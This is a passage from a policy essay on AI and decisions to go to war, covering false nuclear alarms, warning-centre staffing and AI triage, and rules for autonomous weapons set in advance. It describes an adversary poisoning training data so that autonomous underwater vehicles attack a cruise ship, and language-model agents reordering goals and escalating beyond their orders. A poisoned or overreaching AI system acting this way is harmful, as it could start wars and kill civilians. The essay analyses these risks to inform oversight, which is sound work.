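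An immediate launch would have been a catastrophe all three times. In 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. That fits the calculation, in which nearly every alarm is false.

These cases do not prove that waiting is always safe. All the alarms were false, so the cases cannot show how much harm a delay would do in a real attack. They also all ended well, and if one had ended badly, there might have been no survivors to study it.

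They do show which kinds of knowledge worked quickly enough. When there are only minutes to decide, the expert has to be the person at the screen. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in computers that processed the warnings, so officers could find them by asking the sensor stations. In 1983 the sensor was wrong, and Petrov needed some idea of how the United States would attack. He also understood the technology, having helped to write the system's manual. By Davis's standards he was both a domain expert and a technician, though as a lieutenant colonel he was not the kind of high-level decision maker she has in mind.

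AI could remove the check that worked in 1979. If software combined satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single estimate, an officer who wanted a second opinion might have only that estimate to look at. The separate sensor reports should remain available to a person, even if the combined estimate is usually better.

### Forces that can wait

The twelve-minute deadline exists only if a president wants to be able to launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after a warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos that an enemy can locate exactly, but it also has submarines at sea that are hard to find. A president willing to risk losing the silos could wait to learn whether the attack was real, because the submarines could still retaliate hours or days later.

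A British prime minister gains nothing by firing within minutes of an alarm, because Britain has no missiles in silos and always keeps an armed submarine at sea. In 2013 the American government told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack, but it kept the option.

Supporters of the option reply that it deters attack, because an enemy who hopes to destroy the silos must expect to hit empty ones. If giving up the option made a real attack more likely, a calculation about a single alarm would leave out that added risk. This argument is reasonable but weak for a country with submarines, because an enemy who destroyed every silo would still face retaliation.

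The reply works less well for other countries. A state with a few missiles on land and no submarines may lose its ability to retaliate if it waits. Even a state with submarines needs living leaders to give the order and working communications to send it, and an attack on the capital could eliminate both within minutes.

AI may also make hidden forces easier to find. Erskine and Miller describe how constant surveillance with rapid analysis could expose mobile launchers, better ocean sensing could threaten submarines, and cyber attacks might block a launch order. In January 2026 they thought AI was unlikely to make forces vulnerable enough to invite a disarming strike in the foreseeable future. But a leader who merely suspects that the submarines are no longer safe has a reason to fire early. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial intelligence overview* also warns that AI in nuclear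 command systems could weaken confidence in the ability to strike back.

Navies could not respond quickly if AI found a new way to track submarines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first submarine in America's new Columbia class. Construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If the discovery came in 2032, the navy would have to keep relying on submarines designed before it for a long time. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, so governments shouldn't treat this danger as certain. But AI made far more progress in 2026 than most forecasters had expected, and a government planning for 2060 can't assume that submarines will stay hard to find.

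### Using AI to gain time

AI might reduce the time pressure by giving earlier warning. This is plausible for conventional wars. If a system detects unusual rail traffic a month before an invasion, the experts gain a month and can spend several days of it checking the warning.

It is much less plausible for missiles in flight. In the budget above, AI could speed up only detection and assessment. It cannot slow a missile or extend a radar's range beyond the horizon. Amoroso and colleagues argue that people would also need extra time to check the AI's output, which could cancel the gain or leave them with less time than before.

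They give three reasons. Even if a system is very accurate on average, no one may be able to predict whether it is right this time. It can also make strange errors that a human observer would not, as researchers have shown by altering images to fool software. And an official who wants to know why the system reported an attack may have to wait for an explanation that is hard to follow. Their argument is theoretical, and a well-designed system could reduce the problem by showing the separate sensor readings beside its conclusion.

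Earlier warning can also make a crisis worse. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, points out that sensors and software can speed up a warning much more than people can speed up its interpretation. China's large exercises around Taiwan in May 2024 could have been a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. A government that learns of such exercises sooner may take precautions sooner, such as sending ships or consulting allies. The other side responds to those precautions, and soon both sides are reacting to each other's precautions.

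RSIS suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI-assisted warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that would be hard to undo?
- Does it close off other options before anyone is confident of what is happening?

By asking these questions, a government could decide which steps to take quickly and which to take slowly. Waking the experts, redirecting a satellite and cancelling leave at a headquarters are small steps that are easy to undo. An officer could order all of them within a minute of a warning, while the decision to strike waited for someone to check the warning. However, the most useful precautions are often visible to an adversary. Dispersing aircraft protects them from a surprise attack but also looks like preparation to launch one.

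In Erskine's report, Zala similarly proposes limiting the uses of AI-assisted warning data. One use he considers suitable is calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack. If the warning were false, a vehicle or ship would have moved unnecessarily, but nobody would have fired. He also suggests using AI to spot anomalies, which could make a state more confident that its own forces would survive. That would reduce the pressure to act quickly, since a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate later has less reason to retaliate immediately.

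The limit would be hard to enforce. Once a system alerts a submarine to take evasive action, senior officers will know that the system detected something, and no rule can make a president forget a warning. Zala's proposal would need procedures to keep the warning out of the launch decision until a sensor that does not rely on the same software confirms it.

### Deliberate slack

Deciding quickly has drawbacks even when no missile is in flight. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) argues that governments should deliberately keep some "slack" in decisions about force, meaning time and space to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. He compares decision-making without slack to the supply chains that failed during the Covid pandemic. Companies had cut spare parts and time to save money, so they had no reserves when conditions changed.

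He also worries about action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be at least as good. Football goalkeepers show it when they dive for a penalty even though standing still might work better. A screen that keeps showing strike options could encourage the same bias in a minister, because it seldom lists waiting as an option with its own score.

Renic thinks AI is more likely to inform limited uses of force, such as a missile strike or a special forces raid, than a decision to start a full-scale war. Speed is especially tempting in these limited cases, where officials may say that the target will move by dawn and a single strike seems too small to justify a long discussion. But whether the conflict stays small depends on how the other side responds. For Renic, the relevant moral test is how likely the strike is to escalate, which nobody can judge well by looking only at the target.

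Renic's example of Libya shows another weakness in the decision-cycle argument. When NATO countries intervened in 2011, their military victory was never in doubt, and he expects that an AI system would have confirmed it. Libya then collapsed politically. A faster decision would have brought the same victory a few days sooner and left even less time to ask who would govern the country afterwards.

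People who have slack don't always use it well. The American and British governments had months to think about invading Iraq, and still relied on false claims about its weapons. Renic himself says humans have a dismal record of judging the prospects of war. He doesn't say how much slack is enough, and an hour's delay that would matter little before a planned invasion could be fatal during an air raid.

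Slack is also hard to defend inside a government, because its delays are visible whenever an exercise finishes late, while nobody can put a war it prevented in a monthly report. A department that ranks its AI projects by speed will remove any time that looks unused. That may be right in procurement or logistics, but in a decision to start a war, somebody may use that time to call the radar station and check a warning.

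## The argument that experts are too few

Even when no single decision is urgent, a government may face more warnings, assessments and incidents than its qualified experts can examine.

"Scale" can refer to the volume of information, the number of decisions that could lead to war, or the size of the consequences. If satellites take twice as many pictures, someone has to look at the extra ones. If a rival's drones cross the border thirty times a year instead of three, an officer has to decide thirty times whether to shoot. More information and more decisions both take more of experts' time, and it takes years to train another expert. Larger consequences, which Davis gives as a reason to involve experts, don't necessarily add work, because a warning that could lead to 100,000 deaths may take no longer to check than one that could lead to ten.

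An article in Small Wars Journal argues that surveillance now produces data faster than a limited workforce can process it. It attributes the problem more to how institutions are designed than to the technology, so buying more software would not be enough to fix it.

### Alerts, minutes and posts

Suppose a warning centre receives 40 alerts an hour and an expert needs 15 minutes to check each one. The centre then needs ten experts on duty at all times. If new sensors raise the number to 400 alerts an hour, it needs a hundred. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, so the centre would have to employ about 500. Hardly any government could find 500 people who know a rival's armed forces well.

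In practice, ten experts are too few even for 40 alerts, because alerts come in bursts. If twelve arrive together, at least two must wait, even if all ten experts were idle just before. The figures in the table come from applying queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to ten experts who share one queue. The calculation assumes that alerts arrive at random and that checks vary in length around an average of 15 minutes.

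| Alerts per hour | Share of time the experts are busy | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 25 minutes |
| 39 | 97.5% | 55 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | Keeps growing |

A manager might notice that ten experts who together handle 30 alerts an hour are idle a quarter of the time, and remove two of them. An alert's average wait would then rise from 2 minutes to 24.

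The waits in the table are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if any expert could check any alert. A specialist on North Korea may know little about Iran. For one expert working alone, the average wait is the average length of a check multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the expert is busy. At 90 per cent, that is 135 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for ten experts who share a queue. The deep knowledge that Davis values therefore makes the shortage worse, because it makes experts harder to substitute for one another.

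### When software chooses what experts see

Now suppose that software screens out 95 per cent of the 400 alerts, leaving 20 an hour. Five experts can then do the work of a hundred, or seven if the centre wants to keep the average wait below three minutes, but the software determines which alerts they see.

Intelligence agencies already work this way. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* reports that analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, use AI to sort millions of intercepts and focus on the relevant fraction. It also reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines data from satellites, radars and social media.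 Palantir says the platform can notify users when the data match rules they have set. If an analyst set a rule in March to flag 50 vehicles near a border, the platform might not notify them in June of 49 vehicles and a field hospital.

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for workflows in which AI determines which options a commander sees. This differs from automation bias because the commander never sees the alternatives, so teaching commanders to doubt the machine's recommendation would not reveal them. Talbert writes mainly about targeting, but he expects the same problem in intelligence analysis and crisis decisions.

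He saw a small example in a training exercise. An AI system watching a hotel's cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera lower and others higher. After another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his slightly uneven walk. The analyst could do this because the footage still existed and there was time to watch it. An enemy preparing an attack would look for the same kind of gap in the system's coverage.

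The centre would find it hard to know what it was missing. Its software discards 380 alerts an hour, or 9,120 a day. If one in 10,000 of those is important, the centre loses nearly one important alert every day. An extra expert post, staffed around the clock, could check 96 randomly chosen discarded alerts a day and would take more than three months, on average, to find an important one. Officials could learn more quickly by planting invented attacks in the data, as they might to test experts, but this would test the software only on the kinds of attack that somebody had thought of.

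Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations and its own uncertainty. He also wants the people who authorise a strike to be different from those who find the target, though he accepts that separating those jobs can strain manpower. Safeguards like these would use some of the time the screening saved.

A government may already have spent the savings elsewhere. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that decision-support systems can put pressure on commanders to "do more with less". They want the speed and number of decisions to match the quality of the process behind them. They also note that models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Screening software trained in peacetime could fail similarly as war approached, and a centre that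 had cut its staff from a hundred experts to seven would have too few people to take over.

### The intercepts from the Gulf of Tonkin

People can also screen information badly. On 4 August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, but there was no attack that night. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress soon gave President Lyndon Johnson broad authority to use force in the region.

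The NSA's intercepts had seemed to confirm a second attack. Decades later, the NSA historian Hanyok found in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the agency's summary reports on the incident had left out nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts. The missing intercepts showed that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged in a real clash on 2 August. Hanyok thinks people at the agency selected intercepts to support the Navy's account, though he found no conspiracy.

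In the NSA paper *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepts that no attack took place but denies that the agency withheld anything. He says it sent its intercept reports to many officials and told them when a translation was uncertain. One manager recalled that officials in Washington wanted all the intercepts to do their own analysis, and "weren't overly interested in what we thought". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, testified in 1968 that he would have gone ahead with the air strikes without the intercepts.

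Hanyok argues that selective reports misled the government, while Giles argues that officials had the evidence and misread it. If Giles is right, leaders need experts to explain the evidence even when they receive all of it. The agency had only a few trained Vietnamese linguists at the time, and AI translation could have given them many more hours to work out which night the crucial message described.

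AI can relieve shortages like this without choosing what experts see. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article published by the CIA, suggests that AI could do much of the routine updating and summarising that takes up analysts' time, if people checked its work. It also warns that the summaries can be "full of lies". Models have improved a great deal since then, but an agency would still have to subtract the time spent checking their work from the time they saved.

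### Why a check may take longer than 15 minutes

The staffing example assumes that an expert can check an alert in 15 minutes. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, give reasons to expect checks to take longer. They imagine a system in which some models search sensor data for departures from peacetime conditions, while others search intelligence, news and transcripts for anything unusual. The results form a threat analysis, which goes to the decision maker and to further models that suggest strategies. Assaad and Williams describe three kinds of complexity in such a system.

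*Interactive and nonlinear complexity* arises because the parts depend on one another. Five parts can form ten pairs, and twenty can form 190. An error in one part may have a large effect somewhere unexpected. In the imagined system, the model that tracks the adversary was trained on peacetime civilian data. If it gets the adversary's location wrong, the system may recommend an attack on the wrong place. An expert who sees only the recommendation has to work backwards through all the models to find the mistake.

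*Software complexity* comes from models that learn from data and give probable answers by a process people can't easily follow. Assaad and Williams call the result a loss of knowledge, which can lead people to trust a system far too much or not at all. Training normally corrects this by showing people where a system is reliable, but nobody can fully rehearse a decision to go to war. Still, a system's purpose and abilities limit how unpredictable it can be. A program that only counts ships can miscount them, but it can't recommend bombing them. Narrow tools should therefore be quicker to check.

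*Dynamic complexity* concerns how fast AI develops and how widely people use it. Assaad and Williams point out that data can reach a system with different delays. One estimate might combine a radar reading from a minute ago, a satellite image from this morning and a report that waited three days for a translator. The estimate may not describe the situation at any single moment, so the expert has to ask how old each piece of data is.

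If these questions doubled the length of a check, 40 alerts an hour would occupy 20 experts instead of 10. Assaad and Williams have not measured whether the questions lengthen checks. The safety reviews they recommend would also take the same experts' time, though a good review could shorten thousands of later checks.

### Several agencies, several answers

Erskine and Miller expect rival AI systems in the 18 American intelligence agencies, which would add to the experts' work. They quote a Washington insider who says "The N.S.A. won't work with anybody," and they think even different groups within one agency may build their own systems.

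More systems also produce more false alarms. Suppose each agency's system wrongly reports an imminent attack on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. At least one of the 18 systems would then raise a false alarm about one day in six, so a leader who wanted a reason to strike would seldom have to wait long for one.

If three agencies' systems put the chance of an attack at 20, 55 and 80 per cent, the average of 52 is almost useless, and an expert has to find out why the estimates differ. One system may have estimated the chance of a landing within ten days, and another the chance of any use of force this month. Two may rely on the same source or the same commercial model, in which case any agreement between them adds little.

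A government could save its experts some of this work by making every agency answer the same question and list its main sources. Experts could then start with the cases on which the systems disagree most, so that no single model determined what they saw. But they would miss any attack that all the systems had failed to detect.

### Only the decisions that commit the state

Supporters of Davis's proposal can reply that experts would be essential only at the few points where a state commits itself to using force, not for every alert, and that there may be enough experts for those decisions.

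The American missile warning system was organised in a similar way during the Cold War. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that officers held between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Type of conference | Who took part | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 |
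| Missile display, possible threat | The same officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven conferences a day, while senior people joined one every four or five months. A country could staff a system like this with very few senior experts. But the workload was far from steady, rising from about 129 routine conferences a month in 1979 to 360 a month in the first half of 1980.

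So many false alarms can also make people careless. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, as saying after the 1979 alarm that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

The arrangement also depends on duty officers recognising the rare case that senior people need to see. With missiles, they can look for the heat of a launch and a radar track, but the steps that lead a state into a conventional war are much more varied.

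Some of those steps are obvious at the time. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II approved the general mobilisation of the Russian army, withdrew the order that evening, and approved it again the next day. He evidently knew how much it mattered. Earlier that month the German emperor, Wilhelm II, promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia and then left for a cruise. His promise did as much as almost any later order to bring about the war, but he did not act as if it was the most important decision of his life.

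The order that sent the destroyer Maddox into the Gulf of Tonkin looked even more routine. The ship was to collect intelligence along North Vietnam's coast, where an earlier patrol had met no opposition. But South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast under a secret American programme. Hanyok reports that separate officers ran the patrols and the raids, and are not known to have coordinated their planning beyond warning the patrol to stay clear of the raiders. The Maddox was allowed to sail within four nautical miles of islands that the commandos were attacking. In Hanyok's account, the raids and the ship's presence together set off the clash of 2 August, which made the false report two days later believable.

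Talbert suggests protecting human judgement wherever the consequences are irreversible and letting other work move at machine speed. That is a good test for a single order to bomb a port or board a ship, but it works less well when several small, reversible steps add up to a commitment. A rule requiring expert advice before any air strike would have applied to the US strikes on North Vietnam on 5 August 1964, but not to the earlier decision to send the destroyer Maddox to the Gulf of Tonkin.

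A government could deal with those by having a few experts regularly review everything it planned to do near one rival, including patrols, exercises, raids and cyber operations. Six experts meeting for two hours would use 12 hours of expert time a day, compared with 240 for ten posts checking alerts around the clock. Such a group might well have noticed that the Maddox was about to sail past islands under attack.

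The review would also help against a rival that knew which actions brought in the experts and stayed just below that level. Assaad and Williams discuss such "grey zone" operations, in which a state uses coercion that would not normally provoke a military response. A rival might send fishing boats to a disputed island one week, coastguard ships the next and a survey team after that. None of these actions alone would justify calling in the experts, but experts who reviewed them together each week could see where they were leading. A weekly review could not help, however, if two armed drones met near the island and opened fire between sessions.

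## When no one can decide in time: rules and authority set in advance

Two armed drone boats that meet near a disputed island could sink each other before any officer ashore knows they have met. Experts can influence the decision to fire only beforehand, by settling what the boats may do.

### Responses that leave no time

A warship's radar can first detect a cruise missile flying just above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in roughly 90 seconds, and one three times as fast arrives in 30. Hostile software can spread through a network before an engineer has opened the alert. Uncrewed submarines may patrol for months with little contact, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

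Defending against these threats need not start a war. A ship that shoots down a missile over open water has usually harmed nobody. The risk of war grows when the system also attacks the source of the threat. Cyber attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so software that strikes back might disable a hospital in a third country, whose government would see this as an unprovoked attack.

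The system may also respond to an attack that never happened. Either way, one state has used force against another before its own leaders know. The other side's leaders, or their automated systems, may then respond with a real attack. To stop the fighting, someone has to persuade the other side that the first shot was an error.

Ashley Deeks warned in *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) that states may come to see automation as necessary against hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. She argued that using automation to initiate force may amount to letting a machine decide to go to war.

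### Deeks's three scenarios

In her contribution to Erskine's report, Deeks identifies three sources of error: poor training of the system, another state's tampering with its data, and unplanned interaction between two AI systems. She imagines a case of each, all involving armed underwater vehicles that a country, State A, builds to defend itself.

The first case involves a flawed system. State A's vehicles stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles at the source of any attack or imminent threat they detect. The navy has put them through its usual tests, including some under realistic conditions. Two warships from State B then cross State A's territorial sea, which international law allows if they do nothing threatening. The vehicles classify the crossing as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The engineers may have used poor data or made the system too sensitive, but the cause may never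 be known.

In the poisoned-system case, State B secretly corrupts the data on which State A trains its vehicles. The vehicles then classify a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, registered in neighbouring State C, as a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval operations centre on State C's territory. Without firing a weapon itself, State B has caused State A to attack State C unintentionally.

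The third case involves two competing systems. Each navy has tested its own vehicles, but neither expected them to meet another country's machines. The encounter unfolds in four steps:

1. State A's vehicles detect State B's just outside State A's territorial sea. They move closer and use sonar to learn about the other vehicles' equipment.
2. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as their designers intended.
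3. State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source.
4. State B's vehicles treat any shot in their direction as an attack. They fire missiles and sink State A's vehicles.

A warning shot works between crews because people understand that the gunner missed on purpose. State B's software has no category for a deliberate miss. Every step followed a rule that one of the navies had chosen, and each rule probably looked sensible to the people who wrote it.

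### How careful a state has to be

The UN Charter does not specify how sure a state must be before it uses force in self-defence. On a strict reading, a state that responds with force to an attack that never happened has broken the law, however careful it was. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it acted on a mistake about the facts, and several other governments seemed to agree.

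Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. With an automated system, most of the relevant judgement comes before deployment. She would expect a state to train the system on enough good data, test it thoroughly and review whether the weapon is lawful. She adds further checks, such as demanding very high confidence in the system's performance, having friendly hackers attack it and running it against an opposing system. If governments think reasonableness does not require these further checks, she wants them to consider a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that does.

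| Scenario | Reasonableness without the extra checks | With the extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | State A may escape responsibility if it can show that its mistake was honest and reasonable | State A is probably responsible, because better testing should have prevented the error |
| Poisoned system | State A is probably responsible if the tampering came before its tests; the answer is less clear if it came later and security was reasonable | State A is probably responsible unless its security was very strong and it could not have foreseen such an intrusion |
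| Competing systems | Both states probably acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen the encounter | The same conclusion, with less room for doubt |

The saboteur's responsibility depends partly on what it could foresee. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that a state's conduct may cause harm that is too indirect or unforeseeable to justify holding the state legally responsible. Deeks thinks the argument that State B caused an unlawful use of force is stronger if State B could foresee that its tampering would make the vehicles launch missiles.

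Lawyers would reach these answers months later, but State C's government might have only hours to decide on its response, while television showed a burning cruise ship. Deeks therefore thinks that State A would need to contact State C immediately and might have to share technical evidence of the error. State A's navy would be very reluctant to share it, since State C could also use the evidence to learn how to defeat the vehicles.

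### What experts could settle beforehand

The main compromise is for experts to write the conditions for automatic action before anyone deploys the system. Naval officers, lawyers, engineers and specialists on the rival could agree on rules for a patrol near the island. The vehicles might, for example:

- fire only at a weapon approaching a crewed ship, and never in response to sonar or jamming;
- never fire at a vessel that may have people on board;
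- use at most two interceptors against each incoming weapon;
- lose their authority to fire after 72 hours, or outside a marked area, unless an officer renews it;
- withdraw and report if the situation fits none of the rules.

The ban on responding to jamming would have prevented the fight in Deeks's third scenario. Keeping State A's vehicles two kilometres away from foreign ones would probably have prevented it too. A specialist who knew that State B's vehicles jammed sonar could have pointed this out at the first meeting.

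Rivals can also agree on some rules. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies settled how their ships should signal and keep clear of each other. A similar agreement today could give uncrewed vessels a shared signal for "keep away", so that none would need to fire a warning shot.

Testing would show whether the rules work. In Erskine's report, Deeks suggests that Australia and its closest intelligence allies run their AI systems against one another, in both friendly and hostile roles. But allies may build similar systems, so these tests could miss what a rival's system would do. Deeks also wants open reviews after any error, modelled on military investigations of civilian casualties. Those reviews should include cases in which a system nearly fired, because a navy will have many more of these to learn from than actual errors.

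American policy already contains some of these limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area their commanders intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

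But the directive exempts some of the fastest systems from that senior review. The exemptions cover supervised systems that intercept sudden attacks on bases and crewed ships, and supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities at all. Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. An underwater vehicle might not qualify, because an operator can hardly supervise it when it is out of contact.

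The directive's central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has no agreed definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are working to short deadlines.

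### Nuclear authority in the Cold War

Governments faced a similar problem before they could delegate to machines. In the 1950s, American officials feared that Soviet bombers would arrive before anyone could reach the president. They turned to pre-delegation, which authorizes a subordinate in advance to use force if stated conditions are met.

Experts helped bring about advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of surprise attack. Its 42 outside experts met 307 times. After months of study, they recommended making nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence, with "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).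 Eisenhower granted that authority in April 1956.

In late 1959 Eisenhower approved wider instructions on using nuclear weapons for the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he tightened the wording to prevent an accidental or reckless launch. The instructions listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as missiles from a submarine or a major assault on large American forces abroad. Commanders held this authority only until they could reach the president or a successor.

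Experts might write similar limits for a machine. But Eisenhower's instructions still left a dangerous gap. They did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks on forces abroad from conventional ones, so if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

The instructions also outlasted the president who wrote them. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" might start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried in 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. A year later he still recommended an updated version, which President Johnson approved. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence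 That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes the update as "basically the same" as Eisenhower's version. Rules for automated systems should expire whenever a new leader takes office, so that the leader has to read them before renewing them.

The people who wrote the air-defence rules had not planned for bombers from the south, but during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 there were Soviet bombers in Cuba. General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defence, asked the Joint Chiefs whether his authority to use nuclear weapons still applied there. He thought it "imperative" to use the most destructive weapons against a raid, and noted that most of his Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. The Chiefs told forces around Florida to use conventional weapons unless events elsewhere showed a wider attack.

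Gerhart wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons, but he noticed that the rules might not fit and asked his superiors, which gave them a chance to refuse. A machine with the same authority would have needed a rule for when to ask, and the people who forgot about the south would probably have left that rule out too.

Eisenhower also wanted a senior official to meet his commanders and make sure that they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. Nobody can have that conversation with a thousand copies of a program, all of which may make the same mistake on the same day. One advantage of a program over a general is that it will not exceed its authority out of anger or ambition.

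The Soviet Union later came closer to automation with a system called Perimeter. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

### Judgement in the design or at the last moment

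In his Modern War Institute commentary, Michael Santoro argues that people exercise judgement more reliably when they design a system than when they override it at the last minute. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van may let a bomb through if they wait, or kill innocent people if they shoot. No person or machine can eliminate both risks, so somebody has to decide how much of each to accept. Commanders and lawyers can spend weeks on that decision if they make it in advance, instead of leaving it to a tired gunner who has only seconds.

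Santoro would still have people watch the system, but for signs that it was failing as a whole rather than to approve each shot. Designers, buyers and commanders would each be accountable for their part, with heavier consequences for recklessness than for an honest mistake. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly objects that talk of a "loop" implies constant oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. It places human judgement in the decision to authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon.

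This is persuasive for missile interception. Engineers know how missiles fly and can test a defence hundreds of times. A person who has eight seconds to approve each interception probably adds little. Patriot crews in Iraq, for example, accepted false warnings about friendly aircraft, and three people died as a result.

Santoro's argument is less persuasive for a decision that could start a war. One objection is that nobody can foresee the crisis that matters, as the air-defence planners discovered. Santoro replies that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under pressure will probably do no better. But Stanislav Petrov did better in 1983, when he doubted a Soviet early-warning system's report of five missiles because such a small attack made no sense. Santoro's van example is also set in a war that has already begun, in which soldiers may have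 seen hundreds of vans. People who write rules for the first shot of a war have no comparable experience to draw on.

In his reply, he also overlooks that designers can tell the machine not to fire in situations they cannot foresee. That rule would be terrible for a warship with 200 sailors aboard and an unfamiliar missile approaching, but it is a good one for an uncrewed vessel, which a navy can accept losing. Deeks finds it unclear whether the law even allows such a vessel to fire back when no human life is at risk.

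Experts also need to know roughly how a system will behave before they can write rules for it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that behaviour is much harder to predict for agents based on language models, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. If a commander tells such an agent to maintain air superiority over an area, it can set its own smaller goals and reorder them when a new aircraft appears. Davidovic thinks that human judgement before deployment is ineffective in the parts of an operation that the agent runs, because the agent is free to take the initiative and interpret information.

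She writes about lethal force on the battlefield, but the problem could be worse before a war. An agent with orders to protect an island might send drones closer to a rival's fleet to get a better view, and the rival might mistake this for the start of an attack. A simple program that can only intercept missiles would miss more of what was happening, but it could not send drones toward the fleet. Governments should therefore keep language-model agents out of automated self-defence, even if they perform better than simple programs in tests.

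### Are the authors of the rules in the loop?

Experts who write rules make important decisions, so a government could claim to have followed Davis's advice on experts while ignoring her call to ban automated decisions to resort to force.

Davidovic offers a useful way to judge that claim. According to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), she thinks policies should specify why humans are involved, what kind of involvement is needed and exactly what the policy covers. If the purpose is to balance missed attacks against false alarms, experts can do that in advance. They can also accept responsibility for the rules, as long as the government records their names and what they approved. But experts who finished their work months earlier cannot help if the purpose is to work out why a neighbour has moved its ships tonight.

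Experts who write the rules in advance are more like legislators than judges. A legislator decides what counts as self-defence in general, without hearing any particular defendant's case. Similarly, these experts have approved a type of action without seeing the action itself, so they are not in the loop when the machine fires. Their work makes an automated system safer, but a system that could start a war would still break Davis's ban.

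### Stopping a weapon and striking back

Davis's ban still needs a boundary. A workable one would let a machine stop a weapon already approaching, but only a person could order force against another state's territory, forces or computer networks. The machine could protect people in the seconds available, and their government would then have time to find out what happened.

An accident on 9 March 2022 shows why this would be useful. India mistakenly launched an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. An automatic defence could have shot it down without making the situation worse, but an automatic strike on the launch site could have started a war between two nuclear powers. Pakistan protested, and India later dismissed three air force officers.

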